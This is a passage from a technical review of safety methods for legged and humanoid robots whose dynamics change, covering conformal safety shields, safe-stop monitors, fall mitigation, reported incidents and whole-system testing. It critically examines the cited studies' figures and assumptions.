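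A simplified example uses two hand-picked basis functions. Suppose a robot's movement in each step is b₁ times the commanded movement plus b₂ times its previous movement. On the training floor, b₁ is 0.9 and b₂ is 0.1, so the robot moves nearly as commanded. On a polished floor, the robot starts from rest and is commanded twice to move 10 centimetres forward. It moves 4 centimetres the first time and 6.4 the second. The first movement gives b₁ = 0.4. The second gives 6.4 = 0.4 × 10 + b₂ × 4, so b₂ = 0.6.

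After a few more such commands, the robot moves nearly 10 centimetres per step and is 9 centimetres from the edge of the safe set. The margin Γ is 2 centimetres.

| Commanded movement | Predicted movement | Predicted clearance | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm forward | 10 cm | −1 cm | −5 | Removed |
| None | 6 cm | 3 cm | −1 | Removed |
| 10 cm backward | 2 cm | 7 cm | +3 | Allowed |

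With the weights for the training floor, the middle row would have a predicted movement of 1 centimetre and a score of +4. The shield would have let the robot coast, although it would actually have slid 6 centimetres.

### What the benchmarks show

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on two simple simulated vehicles that had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects and drive in circles while avoiding hazards. In training, they scaled gravity and other physical parameters by factors between 0.25 and 1.75. In the final tests, they added obstacles and used factors outside that range, as low as 0.1 and as high as 2.5. They also changed the controller's training to reward it for choosing actions with few expected violations.

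They compared the method with four others. TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag, which penalise violations during training, did the tasks well but had more violations. CPO, which limits violations more strictly, had few violations but often failed to learn the task. USL, which also corrects actions at run time, did well in the circle task and badly in the others. The new method had low violation rates with only a modest loss of task performance, and combining the shield with the new training method worked better than using either alone. The four competitors received the true hidden parameters, which gave them an advantage over the new method. However, the comparison used only three training runs per method.

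The shield had to check candidates in about 6% to 23% of steps, depending on the task, and increased a run's computation time by at most about 14%.

In 2025, Kwon and colleagues described performance as stable when they changed the number of candidate actions, but in their January 2026 revision they report no consistent pattern. They attribute this to large prediction errors, which widen the margin and can also put the candidates in the wrong order. With five candidates, the violation rate was lower than that of RCPO, another method that penalises violations, in six of eight tasks, but with ten candidates it was lower in only four. Five candidates cut violations from 2.47% of steps to 1.38% in the best case and raised them from 1.69% to 2.43% in the worst. Many of these differences are no larger than the spread between training runs, so the evidence that the shield reduces violations is weaker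 than the 2025 conclusions suggest.

All of these tests were in simulation, and the vehicles in the benchmark cannot fall over. Nobody has shown that the method keeps a real robot upright or away from people.

### What the theorem assumes

Both versions prove the same limit on the long-run share of unsafe steps:

unsafe share ≤ δ + ε × (1 − δ)

Here ε is the average chance that no candidate action passes the check. If a safe action is always available, ε is zero and the limit is δ. A δ of 2% allows 20 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. If no safe action is available in 5% of steps, the limit rises to 6.9%. The theorem does not specify how large ε is, and if ε is 1, the limit is 100%, which guarantees no safety.

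The shield predicts only one step ahead, which can make ε large near people. A robot whose next position is safe may already be unable to stop in time, and soon no candidate passes the shield. Kwon and colleagues rely on the controller's training to avoid such situations and say that complex tasks could use longer predictions.

The proof also needs several assumptions:

- The hidden parameters stay fixed within a run, so the theorem does not cover a robot that picks up a parcel halfway through.
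- The robot's state includes its own position and the positions of nearby obstacles.
- The shield draws enough candidates to find a safe action if one exists.
- At every step, the prediction error stays within the margin with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Kwon and colleagues argue that fixed parameters make the errors within a run exchangeable, but successive errors also depend on where the robot is and what it is doing. The 2% of errors that are large could therefore occur mostly in dangerous moments. If the shield is active in 17% of steps and all the large errors happen in those steps, about 12% of the predictions in them are wrong.

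The 2025 abstract also claims that the method finds the best-performing controller among the safe ones. The printed proof derives the limit on violations but does not show that the shielded controller performs best.

### Adaptive conformal inference

The shield's margin changes as errors arrive, by a method called *adaptive conformal inference*. Unlike the fixed conformal thresholds described earlier, it corrects itself after each prediction:

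new working rate = old working rate + λ × (target rate − error)

The error is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the margin and 0 if it fell inside. The method sets the next margin so that the fraction of past errors exceeding it would have equaled the working rate, so a lower working rate means a wider margin. The constant λ controls how fast the method reacts.

With a target of 5% and λ at 0.05, one error lowers the working rate from 5% to 0.25%. A second error in a row makes the rate negative. The margin is then infinite by convention, so no action counts as certainly safe. Each correct prediction afterwards raises the rate by only 0.25 percentage points, so the margin stays infinite for 18 correct predictions, about a third of a second at 50 Hz.

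This rule has a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the data. After T steps, the observed error rate differs from the target by at most

(1 − target rate + λ) / (λT)

for any target below 50%. In the example, the difference is at most 2 percentage points after 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 Hz. After 50 steps it is at most 40 percentage points, so the guarantee says almost nothing about any single second, which is about how long a fall takes. It limits the long-run rate of errors, not the chance of an error at the next step. The rule also reacts only after an error has happened, and on a robot the first error may be the one that causes the collision.

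In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) applied the rule to a filter based on a learned reachability value. Their method, ACoFi, calculates a range of possible safety values for each proposed action. If the range suggests that the action might be unsafe, a learned safe controller takes over. When the filter's predictions turn out wrong, the range widens and the safe controller takes over earlier.

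Huriot and colleagues prove that the long-run rate of wrong ranges stays below a chosen limit, which they call a "soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee". In tests on a simulated car and a simulated benchmark, ACoFi had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially under unfamiliar conditions. However, the guarantee applies to the rate of wrong ranges rather than collisions, and it does not account for how much harm each wrong range causes, which may be none in an empty room but fatal next to a staircase.

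### When the filter's own model is wrong

An adaptive filter can only correct errors that appear in its error signal. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studies filters that use a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change. The filter learns its safety values from the motion that the world model predicts, so if the predictions are too optimistic, the safety values are too.

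Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car on a normal surface. They then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. If the car can turn only as quickly as before, its turning circle is also 1.5 times as wide, so it has to steer away from an obstacle sooner. In the example Cao and Bansal show, three existing filters did not steer the car away soon enough, and it hit the obstacle.

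One filter measured how much several networks' predictions disagreed. The disagreement stayed low even in the slippery zone, because all the networks had learned the same wrong speed. ACoFi failed for a different reason. It compares the learned safety value with an updated value calculated from the same model, so on a slippery floor the two can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares the model's prediction with the latest camera image:

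error = distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the image

The filter uses adaptive conformal inference to set a radius from recent prediction errors, then takes the lowest safety value among all latent states within that radius of the next prediction. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius widened, and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also report fewer failures than with earlier filters in their other simulations and on hardware.

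They limit the radius because a very large radius would include latent states that correspond to nothing real and make the filter needlessly cautious. They set this limit from errors in calibration runs, and their theorem assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. A slippery zone missing from the calibration runs breaks this assumption. If the errors exceed the largest allowed radius, the filter can't become any more cautious, so the safety values may again be too high. The theorem also doesn't limit how often the car crashes, because it only covers how often prediction errors exceed the radius.

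### Proofs with a failure budget

Engineers can also prove a filter safe for a whole range of hidden parameters, then narrow the range as measurements come in. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must stop before a given point. The train's actual acceleration is

actual acceleration = θ × commanded acceleration + φ

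where θ and φ are unknown. An expert writes down the model and proves, with a computer proof assistant, that the shield is safe for any values within the current bounds. If B is the strongest braking command, the shield can count on a deceleration of

guaranteed braking = (lowest plausible θ) × B − (highest plausible φ)

Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second with a B of 3 metres per second squared, and that θ could be as low as 0.6 and φ as high as 0.2. The guaranteed braking is then 1.6 metres per second squared, and the robot must keep 70 centimetres for braking. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.9 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.1, it needs only 43 centimetres. The robot therefore starts out cautious and can move more freely as it learns, unlike a robot whose filter adds caution only after errors occur.

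Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designers fix a total failure probability in advance, and each estimate uses part of it. Suppose the total is 1 in 10,000 and each measured acceleration has a typical error of 0.5 metres per second squared. Using the whole total on one average of 25 measurements gives a margin of 0.37. Using a tenth of it gives 0.43 and leaves enough for nine more estimates. Using that tenth after four measurements gives a margin of 1.07, which is nearly useless. Feng and colleagues let a learned component decide when to estimate. A bad decision can waste some of the allowed failure probability and leave the robot too cautious, but it can't invalidate the proof.

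The proof depends on the model. In this example, θ and φ never change, and new measurements can only make the shield more permissive. If a robot learned its bounds while empty and then picked up a heavy load, the shield would still allow the shorter braking distance. The bounds would have to return to their cautious starting values whenever the load might have changed.

Feng and colleagues handle gradual changes in a different example, where the slope of a train track varies. The proof assumes that the slope's effect changes by at most k per metre, so the bound loosens as the train moves away from the place of measurement. If the measured effect is at most 0.2 metres per second squared and k is 0.1 per metre, the bound five metres further on is 0.7. The same idea could describe a floor that gradually becomes smoother, but the change at the edge of a puddle is too abrupt for a small k.

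### The first moments after a change

Every estimate from recent motion is out of date just after the dynamics change. If a robot estimates its braking from the last 0.4 seconds of readings, half of those readings still come from the empty robot 0.2 seconds after it picks up a load. In the running example of a robot that brakes at 3 metres per second squared when empty and 2 when loaded, a simple average would then give 2.5. The filter would allow for a stopping distance of 0.68 metres, but the loaded robot needs 0.79. An estimate that uses all the data since the robot started adapts far more slowly, because after a minute at 50 Hz it contains 3,000 old readings.

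Kwon and colleagues' shield applies no conformal margin for the first 100 steps of each run, while it collects errors for calibration. At 50 Hz, it would use predictions for two seconds without allowing for their errors, when the weights are based on the least data. Cao and Bansal instead begin with the largest allowed radius, which is the better choice near people.

The robot's software can anticipate many changes in dynamics because it can detect the events that cause them, such as the gripper closing, someone attaching a tool, or the robot crossing from carpet to tile. At each of these events, the filter can assume the worst expected load and friction, slow the robot down, and loosen these restrictions only when the new estimate of the dynamics has settled. The software can't anticipate a spill or a failing motor this way, so the filter still needs some permanent safety margin.

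### Parameters that gentle motion does not reveal

If a robot slows at 1 metre per second squared without slipping, the floor's friction coefficient must be at least 0.1, but it could be 0.15 or 0.8. The filter should therefore assume no more grip than the robot has recently demonstrated.

The same difficulty appears in the train example, where θ is estimated from pairs of measurements by dividing the difference in actual acceleration by the difference in commanded acceleration. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.5 metres per second squared, the error in θ is about 0.35 when the two commands differ by 2, but about 7 when they differ by 0.1. A smoothly driven machine would need thousands of measurements to estimate θ as accurately as it could from one firm brake application.

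If the robot has made only gentle movements, many different sets of function encoder weights fit the data equally well, but they may give different predictions for an emergency stop. The prediction errors on gentle movements will be small, so the conformal margin will be small too. When the filter needs to predict hard braking, it will have no data on it, and the margin won't account for the missing data.

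Deliberate tests can supply the missing data if the tests themselves are safe. A mobile robot can brake hard in an empty corridor before entering a crowded room, and an arm can lift a new object one centimetre before swinging it over a table. Each result applies only to the floor or object tested.

### Changes outside the learned basis

The least-squares calculation always returns a set of weights, even when no set describes the robot. Dao and Fern tied a spring across a Go2's leg, and no set would describe that robot if every basis function had come from robots without springs. The calculation would instead return weights for the springless robot that behaves most like it, perhaps one with weak motors, and the predictions would be for that robot. Kwon and colleagues did not test a new mechanism like the spring. Their unfamiliar robots had more extreme values of the same parameters.

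If the predictions are still poor after the weights have had time to settle, the basis probably can't represent the robot's current dynamics. The conformal margin then widens, which makes the shield stricter. If no candidate passes, the shield takes the one with the highest score, but the scores come from the same poor predictions. A persistent error should therefore trigger a fallback controller that doesn't use those predictions.

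As LOAD's results with heavy payloads showed, even a correct estimate is little help outside the controller's training range. Engineers can check for this at run time by comparing each estimate with that range. If the estimate is 11 kilograms and the controller trained with up to 8, that is a reason to stop and unload the robot.

### One estimate for both controller and filter

In Kwon and colleagues' design, the controller and the shield use the same weights. This saves computation, but it means the shield can make the same mistakes as the controller, which it is there to catch. If the shared estimate treats a full robot as empty, the controller drives too fast and the shield wrongly predicts that the robot can stop. Suppose the controller's and the shield's estimates are each badly wrong in 2% of situations. Both are wrong at once in 0.04% of situations if the estimates are independent,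 but in 2% if they use the same estimate.

A faulty sensor or a late message can cause this even when the load has not changed. Cao and Bansal found that several networks can make the same wrong prediction, so adding a second network helps only a little if both read the same joint encoders and were trained in the same simulator.

The filter's estimate should therefore come from a different source than the controller's where possible, such as a scale in the cargo tray, a force sensor at the wrist or the distance the robot took to stop last time. The filter can also use the heaviest mass the data do not rule out and assume braking no better than engineers have measured on that robot, while the controller uses the most likely mass to walk well. This makes the robot somewhat slower when empty, but an error in the controller's estimate no longer stops the filter from catching unsafe actions.

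## Stopping and falling safely

When a filter can no longer find a safe action, or a monitor detects dynamics that the controller cannot handle, the robot has to stop. For an arm bolted to a table, this usually means cutting the power. Brakes then lock the joints and the arm comes to rest, though it may drop what it holds.

A Category 0 stop cuts power immediately. On a walking humanoid this causes a fall, which may be more dangerous than the original hazard, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains. Only the motors keep the legs from folding, and a robot in mid-step also needs them to place the next foot.

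If a 35-kilogram humanoid 1.3 metres tall falls and its centre of mass drops 0.6 metres, gravity adds about 200 joules, roughly five times its kinetic energy when walking at 1.5 metres per second. The robot can land on anything within about 1.3 metres, so a half-metre margin does not protect a bystander if it falls.

Most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable when still, according to the engineering association IEEE (2025). ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a committee draft, would cover industrial robots that must balance actively. Legged robots also need room to stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* advises operators of its RBQ robot to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre on flat ground and possibly more on slopes.

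### Where a safe stop is possible

A humanoid's emergency stop has to start a fallback controller instead of cutting the power. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define a safe stop as one that reaches a stable final posture without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint exceeding its limits on the way. They express the *stoppability* of a state as a probability:

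stoppability = P(the fallback reaches the final posture in time, and every state on the way is safe)

This probability depends on both the starting state and the fallback controller. If a humanoid has one hand under a shelf, a fallback that raises the arms will push that hand into the shelf, while one that keeps the arms still will not. But if the hand is holding something heavy at arm's length, keeping the arms still could tip the robot over.

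In Sun and colleagues' tests, a Unitree G1 took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. The fallback controller brought the robot to an upright stance with its arms raised beside its body, regardless of its surroundings. Most unsafe stops were upper-body collisions while the legs stood still.

Their method, PRISM, trains a network to predict whether a stop from the current state would be safe. It works as follows:

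1. The robot performs the task while software records its joint readings and position. On the real G1, the obstacles are virtual and a headset overlays them on the scene, so the robot cannot hit them.
2. A simulator recreates a recorded state and runs the fallback controller from there. The state gets the label "unsafe" if the robot collides or falls, and "safe" if it reaches the final posture without incident.
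3. The network trains on these labels. Each trial stop gives only a yes or no, but if eight in ten stops from similar states succeed, the best prediction for those states is 0.8.
4. The software finds the regions where the network's errors are largest, which tend to lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. It then samples new runs densely in those regions and sparsely elsewhere, retrains the network, and repeats the process.

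After 17 rounds of PRISM in simulation, the network caught 87.9% of unsafe states, using 7,339 labelled states from 54 runs. With the same number of runs sampled evenly, it caught 89.2% but used 12,564 labelled states. PRISM therefore needed about 40% fewer trial stops for similar accuracy.

The evidence that PRISM is more accurate for the same effort is weaker. Sampling states evenly caught only 78.3% with about 7,200 labelled states, but those states came from 30 runs, while PRISM's came from 54. With only 30 runs, PRISM caught 73.5% using 4,332 labelled states. The variety of runs may therefore matter as much as the choice of states within them.

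### How strict the monitor should be

The alarm threshold determines how many unsafe states the monitor catches and how many safe ones it accepts. These are simulated results from the same study:

| Threshold | Unsafe states caught | Safe states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.4% | 62% |
| 0.51 | 96.5% | 88.3% |
| 0.53 | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| 0.57 | 81.5% | 98.9% |

At the strictest setting, the monitor misses fewer than one unsafe state in 100 but rejects 38% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues relate this setting to an industrial safety level, but establishing such a level takes much more than one accuracy figure. By their definition, higher thresholds should be stricter, but in their table lower thresholds are stricter, as they would be if the network's output were the chance of an unsafe stop. Anyone deploying the monitor should check which direction is stricter before choosing a threshold.

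The output also shouldn't be read as a probability. More than a third of the safe states and about 18% of the unsafe ones have outputs between 0.47 and 0.57. If the test set was half unsafe, as the description suggests, about a third of the states in that range were unsafe, whereas a calibrated output would imply about half.

Sun and colleagues then tested a monitor on five runs of the real G1 kept out of training. It caught 94.1% of the unsafe states and accepted 70.0% of the safe ones. The labels came from simulated stops, so the result doesn't show how often the real robot would have stopped safely. Five runs is also a small sample, because states within a run resemble one another. A monitor trained on the same number of runs, sampled evenly, caught nearly as many unsafe states (93.3%) and accepted more of the safe ones (77.3%).

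The monitor does not yet trigger the fallback controller, so these tests cannot show that it prevents accidents. If it did trigger stops, it might often prevent the robot from working. In the 54 evenly sampled simulated runs, 28.7% of states were unsafe to stop from, even though nothing was wrong with the robot. Most of these states occurred while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, so a monitor that stopped it before every one of them would rarely let it reach the conveyor.

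A better fallback controller would help more than a stricter threshold. Sun and colleagues suggest using the failed stops to improve the fallback, or adding another controller that first returns the robot to a state from which it can stop. For this task, the added controller might pull the hand back along the path it took before the arms rise.

### More grip, less accurate warnings

The monitor is itself vulnerable to dynamics shift. Sun and colleagues took one trained monitor and changed the simulated robot's physics without retraining it. Changes to joint damping and motor gains made almost no difference, but friction did:

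| Condition | States unsafe to stop from | Unsafe states caught |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 30.5% | 88.8% |
| Lower friction | 30.7% | 86.5% |
| Higher friction | 36.8% | 74.7% |

With higher friction, more stops failed and the monitor missed a larger share of the failures. Unsafe states that the monitor classified as safe rose from about 3% to 9% of all states. These figures are consistent with the monitor detecting the original failures as well as before but missing more than 90% of the new ones.

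Sun and colleagues attribute the new failures to tipping, the danger of extra grip described earlier. When the fallback brakes hard on an ordinary floor, the feet can slip slightly, which slows the robot somewhat. With more grip, the feet stop abruptly and the robot tips over them.

If a robot's centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the floor, ω is about 3.7 per second. If its toes are 12 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass, the capture point moves beyond them once the body's speed exceeds 0.12 × 3.7, or about 0.45 metres per second. Above that speed, a robot whose feet have stopped has to take another step or use its arms and trunk to recover. If the fallback controller makes the robot try to stand still at once, it may not do either in time.

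This explanation is plausible, but Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the new failures involved the robot tipping over. The reported friction ranges also include values below normal, so a floor with consistently high grip could be worse than the table suggests. They did not test a payload, which would change both braking and balance. A deployer should therefore repeat the simulated stops with the heaviest expected load and the full range of floors, then check some of those stops on the real robot in a harness.

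### Falling away from people

If a push or slip has made a safe stop impossible, the robot may still be able to control where it falls. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated G1 to keep every part of its body out of a protected region, such as the space around a person. Falling outside the region counts as safe in their study, whereas in PRISM any fall is a failure, so the two studies' success rates aren't comparable.

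FAITH has a task controller that proposes actions and a learned filter that can change them. Another network, used only in training, predicts the worst harm that will follow an action, even with the best possible response afterwards. Harm here is how far any part of the robot enters the region. The filter learns to minimise

(change to the action)² + λ × (predicted worst harm + margin, if positive)

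The weight λ is large, so avoiding harm takes priority over keeping the original action. Suppose λ is 100 and there is no margin. A step towards a person would keep the robot upright but has a predicted harm of 0.2, which gives a penalty of 20. Falling away requires a change to the original action with a squared size of 4 but has no predicted harm, so the penalty is 4 and the robot falls away. With λ at 10, the penalty for the step would be 2 and the robot would take it. The weight also mattered in a simple one-dimensional test by Zhang and colleagues, where reducing λ to a quarter of its usual value cut the safety rate from 100% to almost zero.

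If every action leads into the region, the filter selects one whose predicted harm is close to the minimum, without needing a separate fallback controller.

Zhang and colleagues tested each method in 4,096 simulated runs. For comparison, they used a barrier filter that treats the humanoid as a single moving point, in its safest setting for the test with pushes.

| Method | Safe runs, walking | Safe runs, after a push | Depth of entry in shared failures |
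|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.4% | 21.5% | 0.253 |
| Simple barrier filter | 99.95% | 84.5% | 0.172 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 85.5% | 0.153 |

The last column covers only pushes after which every method entered the region. FAITH's advantage over the barrier filter after a push is small enough to be due to chance. But both filters are far better than no filter, and in walking FAITH kept more task performance than the barrier filter at the same safety rate.

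Zhang and colleagues tested a real G1 near boxes that represented a person. It recovered its balance after a light push, and after a strong one it fell away from the boxes, onto its legs and torso. These results are qualitative, with no success rate, and they report no tests with altered mass or friction. Their harm measure also does not account for how hard the robot hits, so a slow touch and a blow to the head count the same if they reach equally far into the region.

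To fall away from people, a robot must also detect where they are. The G1's laser scanner updates ten times a second, so a person walking at 1.5 metres per second can move 15 centimetres between scans. In a crowd there may be no clear direction to fall in, so limiting the force of the impact becomes more important.

### Softening the impact

The two simplest responses to a fall are to lock the joints or let them go slack. If a robot 1.3 metres tall locks its joints and topples like a plank, its head hits the floor at about 6 metres per second. Xu and colleagues, who developed the FIRM controller, found that a robot with slack joints, meaning no motor torque, had higher accelerations and joint forces than one using any of their active methods.

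In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict unavoidable falls and a second controller to protect the robot during them. The predictor uses the robot's joint angles and speeds, along with its body's tilt and turning speed. At the recommended setting, it gave an average of 0.41 seconds of warning before impact and raised false alarms in 0.06% of stable states.

At 50 checks a second, that rate would mean a false alarm every 33 seconds on average, and each one could make a stable robot drop to the floor. Normal walking should cause fewer false alarms, since the test runs included deliberate disturbances. The real robot had none in controlled push tests, but Meng and colleagues don't say how many pushes they made.

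Meng and colleagues report that in more than 5,000 simulated falls, the protective controller reduced the average peak contact force by 68.3%, from 4,036 newtons with the walking controller left on to 1,279. The peak was 3,138 newtons in a damping mode, where the motors only resist movement. The protective controller also reduced average peak joint torque by 78.4% compared with the walking controller.

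On a real G1, peak impulse was 286.1 newton-seconds with the protective controller and 367.1 in damping mode, a reduction of 22.1%. This is similar to the 18% reduction in simulation, so the hardware result supports the impulse figures but doesn't confirm the much larger reduction in force.

The absolute values also look too high. An impulse of 286 newton-seconds would change the velocity of a 35-kilogram robot by about 8 metres per second, roughly twice the speed its centre of mass would reach falling from standing. The ratio may still be meaningful if the same error affected both measurements.

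SafeFall protects the robot but takes no account of people. Its training reward weights an impact on the head or hands 2,000 times as heavily as one on the torso. The robot therefore braces with its elbows and sometimes turns its waist 180 degrees, which could injure someone standing beside it. Meng and colleagues say it works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. They also had to retrain the predictor for a walking controller with a different gait, so a payload that changes the gait could make the predictor's warnings less reliable.

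*Robot Crash Course* (Strauch, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets an operator choose the posture in which a two-legged robot ends its fall. In simulation, the robot fell more softly than it did with locked or slack joints. The real robot fell without damage, though the paper reports the hardware tests only qualitatively. An operator could choose a compact posture to keep the limbs away from bystanders.

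Padding can reduce impacts even when the controller fails completely. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered a 42-kilogram humanoid with a material that stays soft in normal movement and stiffens on impact. Their tests on the real robot included slips, trips and power cuts. The robot suffered severe damage after one or two dynamic falls without padding, but still worked after more than 30 falls with it.

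The padding also softened the robot's impact on whatever it hit. When the team pushed the robot over, the peak pressure on the floor fell from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals. When its arm struck a punching bag at a fixed speed, the peak fell from 19.4 to 8.0. The bag test is the most relevant to people, but pressure on a bag does not translate directly into a risk of injury. The team included employees of the robot's manufacturer. It has not yet tested how age, heat and humidity affect the material.

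Padding doesn't need advance warning of a fall or an estimate of the robot's mass or the floor's friction. It therefore still cushions a fall when a change in dynamics makes the fall predictor fail, although a heavier robot hits the ground harder.

### Getting up near people

A fallen robot can also hurt someone with its next movement. In February 2026, footage circulated of a Unitree G1 losing its balance while performing for a crowd in China. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes the robot thrashing its limbs as it hit the ground and striking a man, apparently its operator, who had tried to catch it. The man's nose bled.

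Eren Chen, who shared the footage and claims to work for Booster Robotics, blamed the robot's training. He wrote that the robot learns to do "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall" and that it kicked the man during such an attempt. This is possible, but the video alone is not enough to confirm it. A walking controller that stays on after a fall could also make the robot thrash, because the robot is then far outside the states the controller was trained on. The press accounts include no official finding of a cause and no evidence of a change in mass, friction or geometry.

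A second incident, in Xinjiang in June 2026, did not involve getting up. A humanoid, apparently also a G1, hit a small child in the stomach with a roundhouse kick during a public show, according to Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026). Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026), citing Shanghai Daily, reports that the child was not seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". If so, a detector for abnormal dynamics would have had nothing to detect. Keeping spectators out of reach would have prevented the injury, and a filter that took account of the child's position might have prevented it too.

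In another video that Futurism describes, a G1 imitating a man's martial-arts moves kicked him in the groin. Such clips show that these robots can hurt people, but not how often they do, because people are less likely to post uneventful performances.

The February incident still illustrates a conflict. A robot that gets up quickly can return to work and get out of the way, but anyone who comes to help is safer if it stays still. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how well automatic recovery now works. They kicked a standing 64.5-kilogram humanoid 47 times. It stayed up five times, and its hardware protection was triggered eight times. The other 34 times, it fell and got up by itself, taking an average of 2.6 seconds in the 30 recoveries they timed.

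The robot's ability to get up by itself is impressive, but it is worrying when a person is nearby. The controller receives only a speed command and measurements of the robot's own body, so it would start to get up even if someone were bending over it. Because a single network handles both walking and getting up, there is no switch between controllers where a check for people could go, and a deployer would have to add one separately.

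Robots can also get up more gently, which would be worth a delay of less than half a second. In simulation with the same robot, HoST got up in 1.6 seconds and Fu and colleagues' controller in 2.0, but the robot's joints did 10.7 kilojoules of mechanical work with HoST and only 3.1 with the other controller. Raising this robot's centre of mass by 0.8 metres takes only about 0.5 kilojoules, so much of the remaining work probably went into moving and braking the limbs.

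A robot that has fallen near people should stay down by default. Lying flat on the floor, it is stable without its motors, so cutting the power is usually safe, as it is for an arm. Exceptions include a robot on a staircase or one lying on top of someone, and rescuers need to be able to push its limbs aside. The robot should get up only after a person or a reliable sensor has confirmed that the area is clear. It should also limit its attempts, because heavily loaded humanoids often failed to stand in the simulated tests of FIRM and HoST, and each failed attempt could kick someone.

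## Testing the whole system and stating what it guarantees

A robot with a good controller, monitor and fallback can still hurt someone if the monitor raises the alarm a tenth of a second too late for the fallback to help. Kim and colleagues point out that a method that improves safety in one layer of a robot's software does not guarantee that the complete system is safe. Testers therefore have to evaluate the complete system, and whoever approves the robot has to know what kind of claim the results support.

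### A test procedure

The procedure starts with a list of hazards. For a humanoid that carries parcels, the list might include falling on a person, dropping a parcel on someone's foot, and kicking a bystander while getting up. For each hazard, testers write down which hidden parameters make it worse, which component should prevent it, and which measurement would show that the component had failed. This can reveal defects before the robot is switched on, such as the lack of any component that checks for people before the robot gets up. Kim and colleagues' definition of safety also covers states from which the robot cannot recover, so the list should also include hazards such as an arm holding a pan of hot soup that it can't put down.

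Next, testers vary mass, friction, geometry and delay well beyond the expected ranges. If the heaviest expected parcel weighs 8 kilograms, they might test parcels of up to 12 kilograms to see how abruptly the robot starts to fail. If success drops from 95% to zero between 8 and 9 kilograms, the deployer needs a scale that rejects overweight parcels.

Changing one quantity at a time isn't enough. The robot from the earlier stopping example moves at 1.5 metres per second and reacts in 0.15 seconds. Suppose it starts its response 0.85 metres from a padded dummy:

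| Condition | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.60 m | Stops |
| Half as much mass again | 0.79 m | Stops |
| Extra delay of 0.1 s | 0.75 m | Stops |
| Extra mass and extra delay | 0.94 m | Hits at about 0.6 m/s |

A robot can pass two tests that each change one physical quantity, then fail when both quantities change together. Four quantities with five values each give 625 combinations, and a simulator can run them all. On hardware, testers can use 25 combinations chosen to include every pair of values from any two quantities, then add the worst cases from the simulation. They should also try changes that the simulator cannot represent, such as the spring that Dao and Fern tied across a robot's leg.

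The controller, filter, monitor and fallback should run together in these tests, on the same computer and battery as in service. If the monitor detects 90% of faults, 80% of those alarms come in time, and the fallback then succeeds 90% of the time, only about 65% of faults end safely. The true figure may be lower if a heavy load delays the alarm and weakens the fallback in the same run.

Testers should record four kinds of event, each with a suitable denominator:

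| Event | What to record | Rate per |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collision | Smallest clearance, speed, load and floor | Hour near people |
| Missed detection | Type and size of the fault, and the monitor's score | Run with that fault |
| False alarm | The robot's response, and any new danger it caused | Normal run or hour |
| Failed intervention | Times of the alarm and takeover, and how the run ended | Intervention during a real fault |

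A failed intervention is a run in which the monitor or filter acted but the robot still left the safe set. A run also counts as a failure if an operator has to catch the robot. In their survey of physical AI, Gao and colleagues warn that reducing human intervention may save money but can undermine safety if the robot needed the help.

Gao and colleagues also say that newly trained network weights require validation before release. The same applies to a new gripper, a different floor or a firmware update that changes message timing. Repeating every test after every change is expensive, so testers can start with a fixed set of the hardest runs. They should repeat the full set if those results change or if the change affects a hazard that the hardest runs do not cover.

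Shared test procedures are beginning to appear. iXBT.com's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reports a new international standard that requires walking robots to demonstrate their performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that China's first national humanoid standards include a simulation platform with the same scenes and rules for every manufacturer. These standards help buyers compare robots, but buyers still need to test the robots with the loads and floors of their own workplace.

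### Faults with a common cause

Suppose a controller fails once every 1,000 hours, and its fallback fails in one takeover out of 100. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once every 100,000 hours. But if one controller failure in ten has a cause that also disables the fallback, both fail together about once every 9,200 hours. Making the fallback perfect in all other situations would only improve this to once every 10,000 hours.

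A *common-cause failure* occurs when a single cause makes several parts of a system fail. An unexpected load can do this, since it may make the controller fail, cause errors in the monitor's output and overload the fallback. Hardware faults can also cause such failures.

A sensor fault is the simplest case. If the sensor that measures the direction of gravity is off by 5 degrees, the controller of a humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground will target a centre-of-mass position about 8 centimetres from the correct one. A monitor that reads the same sensor will register the robot as upright, and a fallback that reads it will balance around the same wrong angle.

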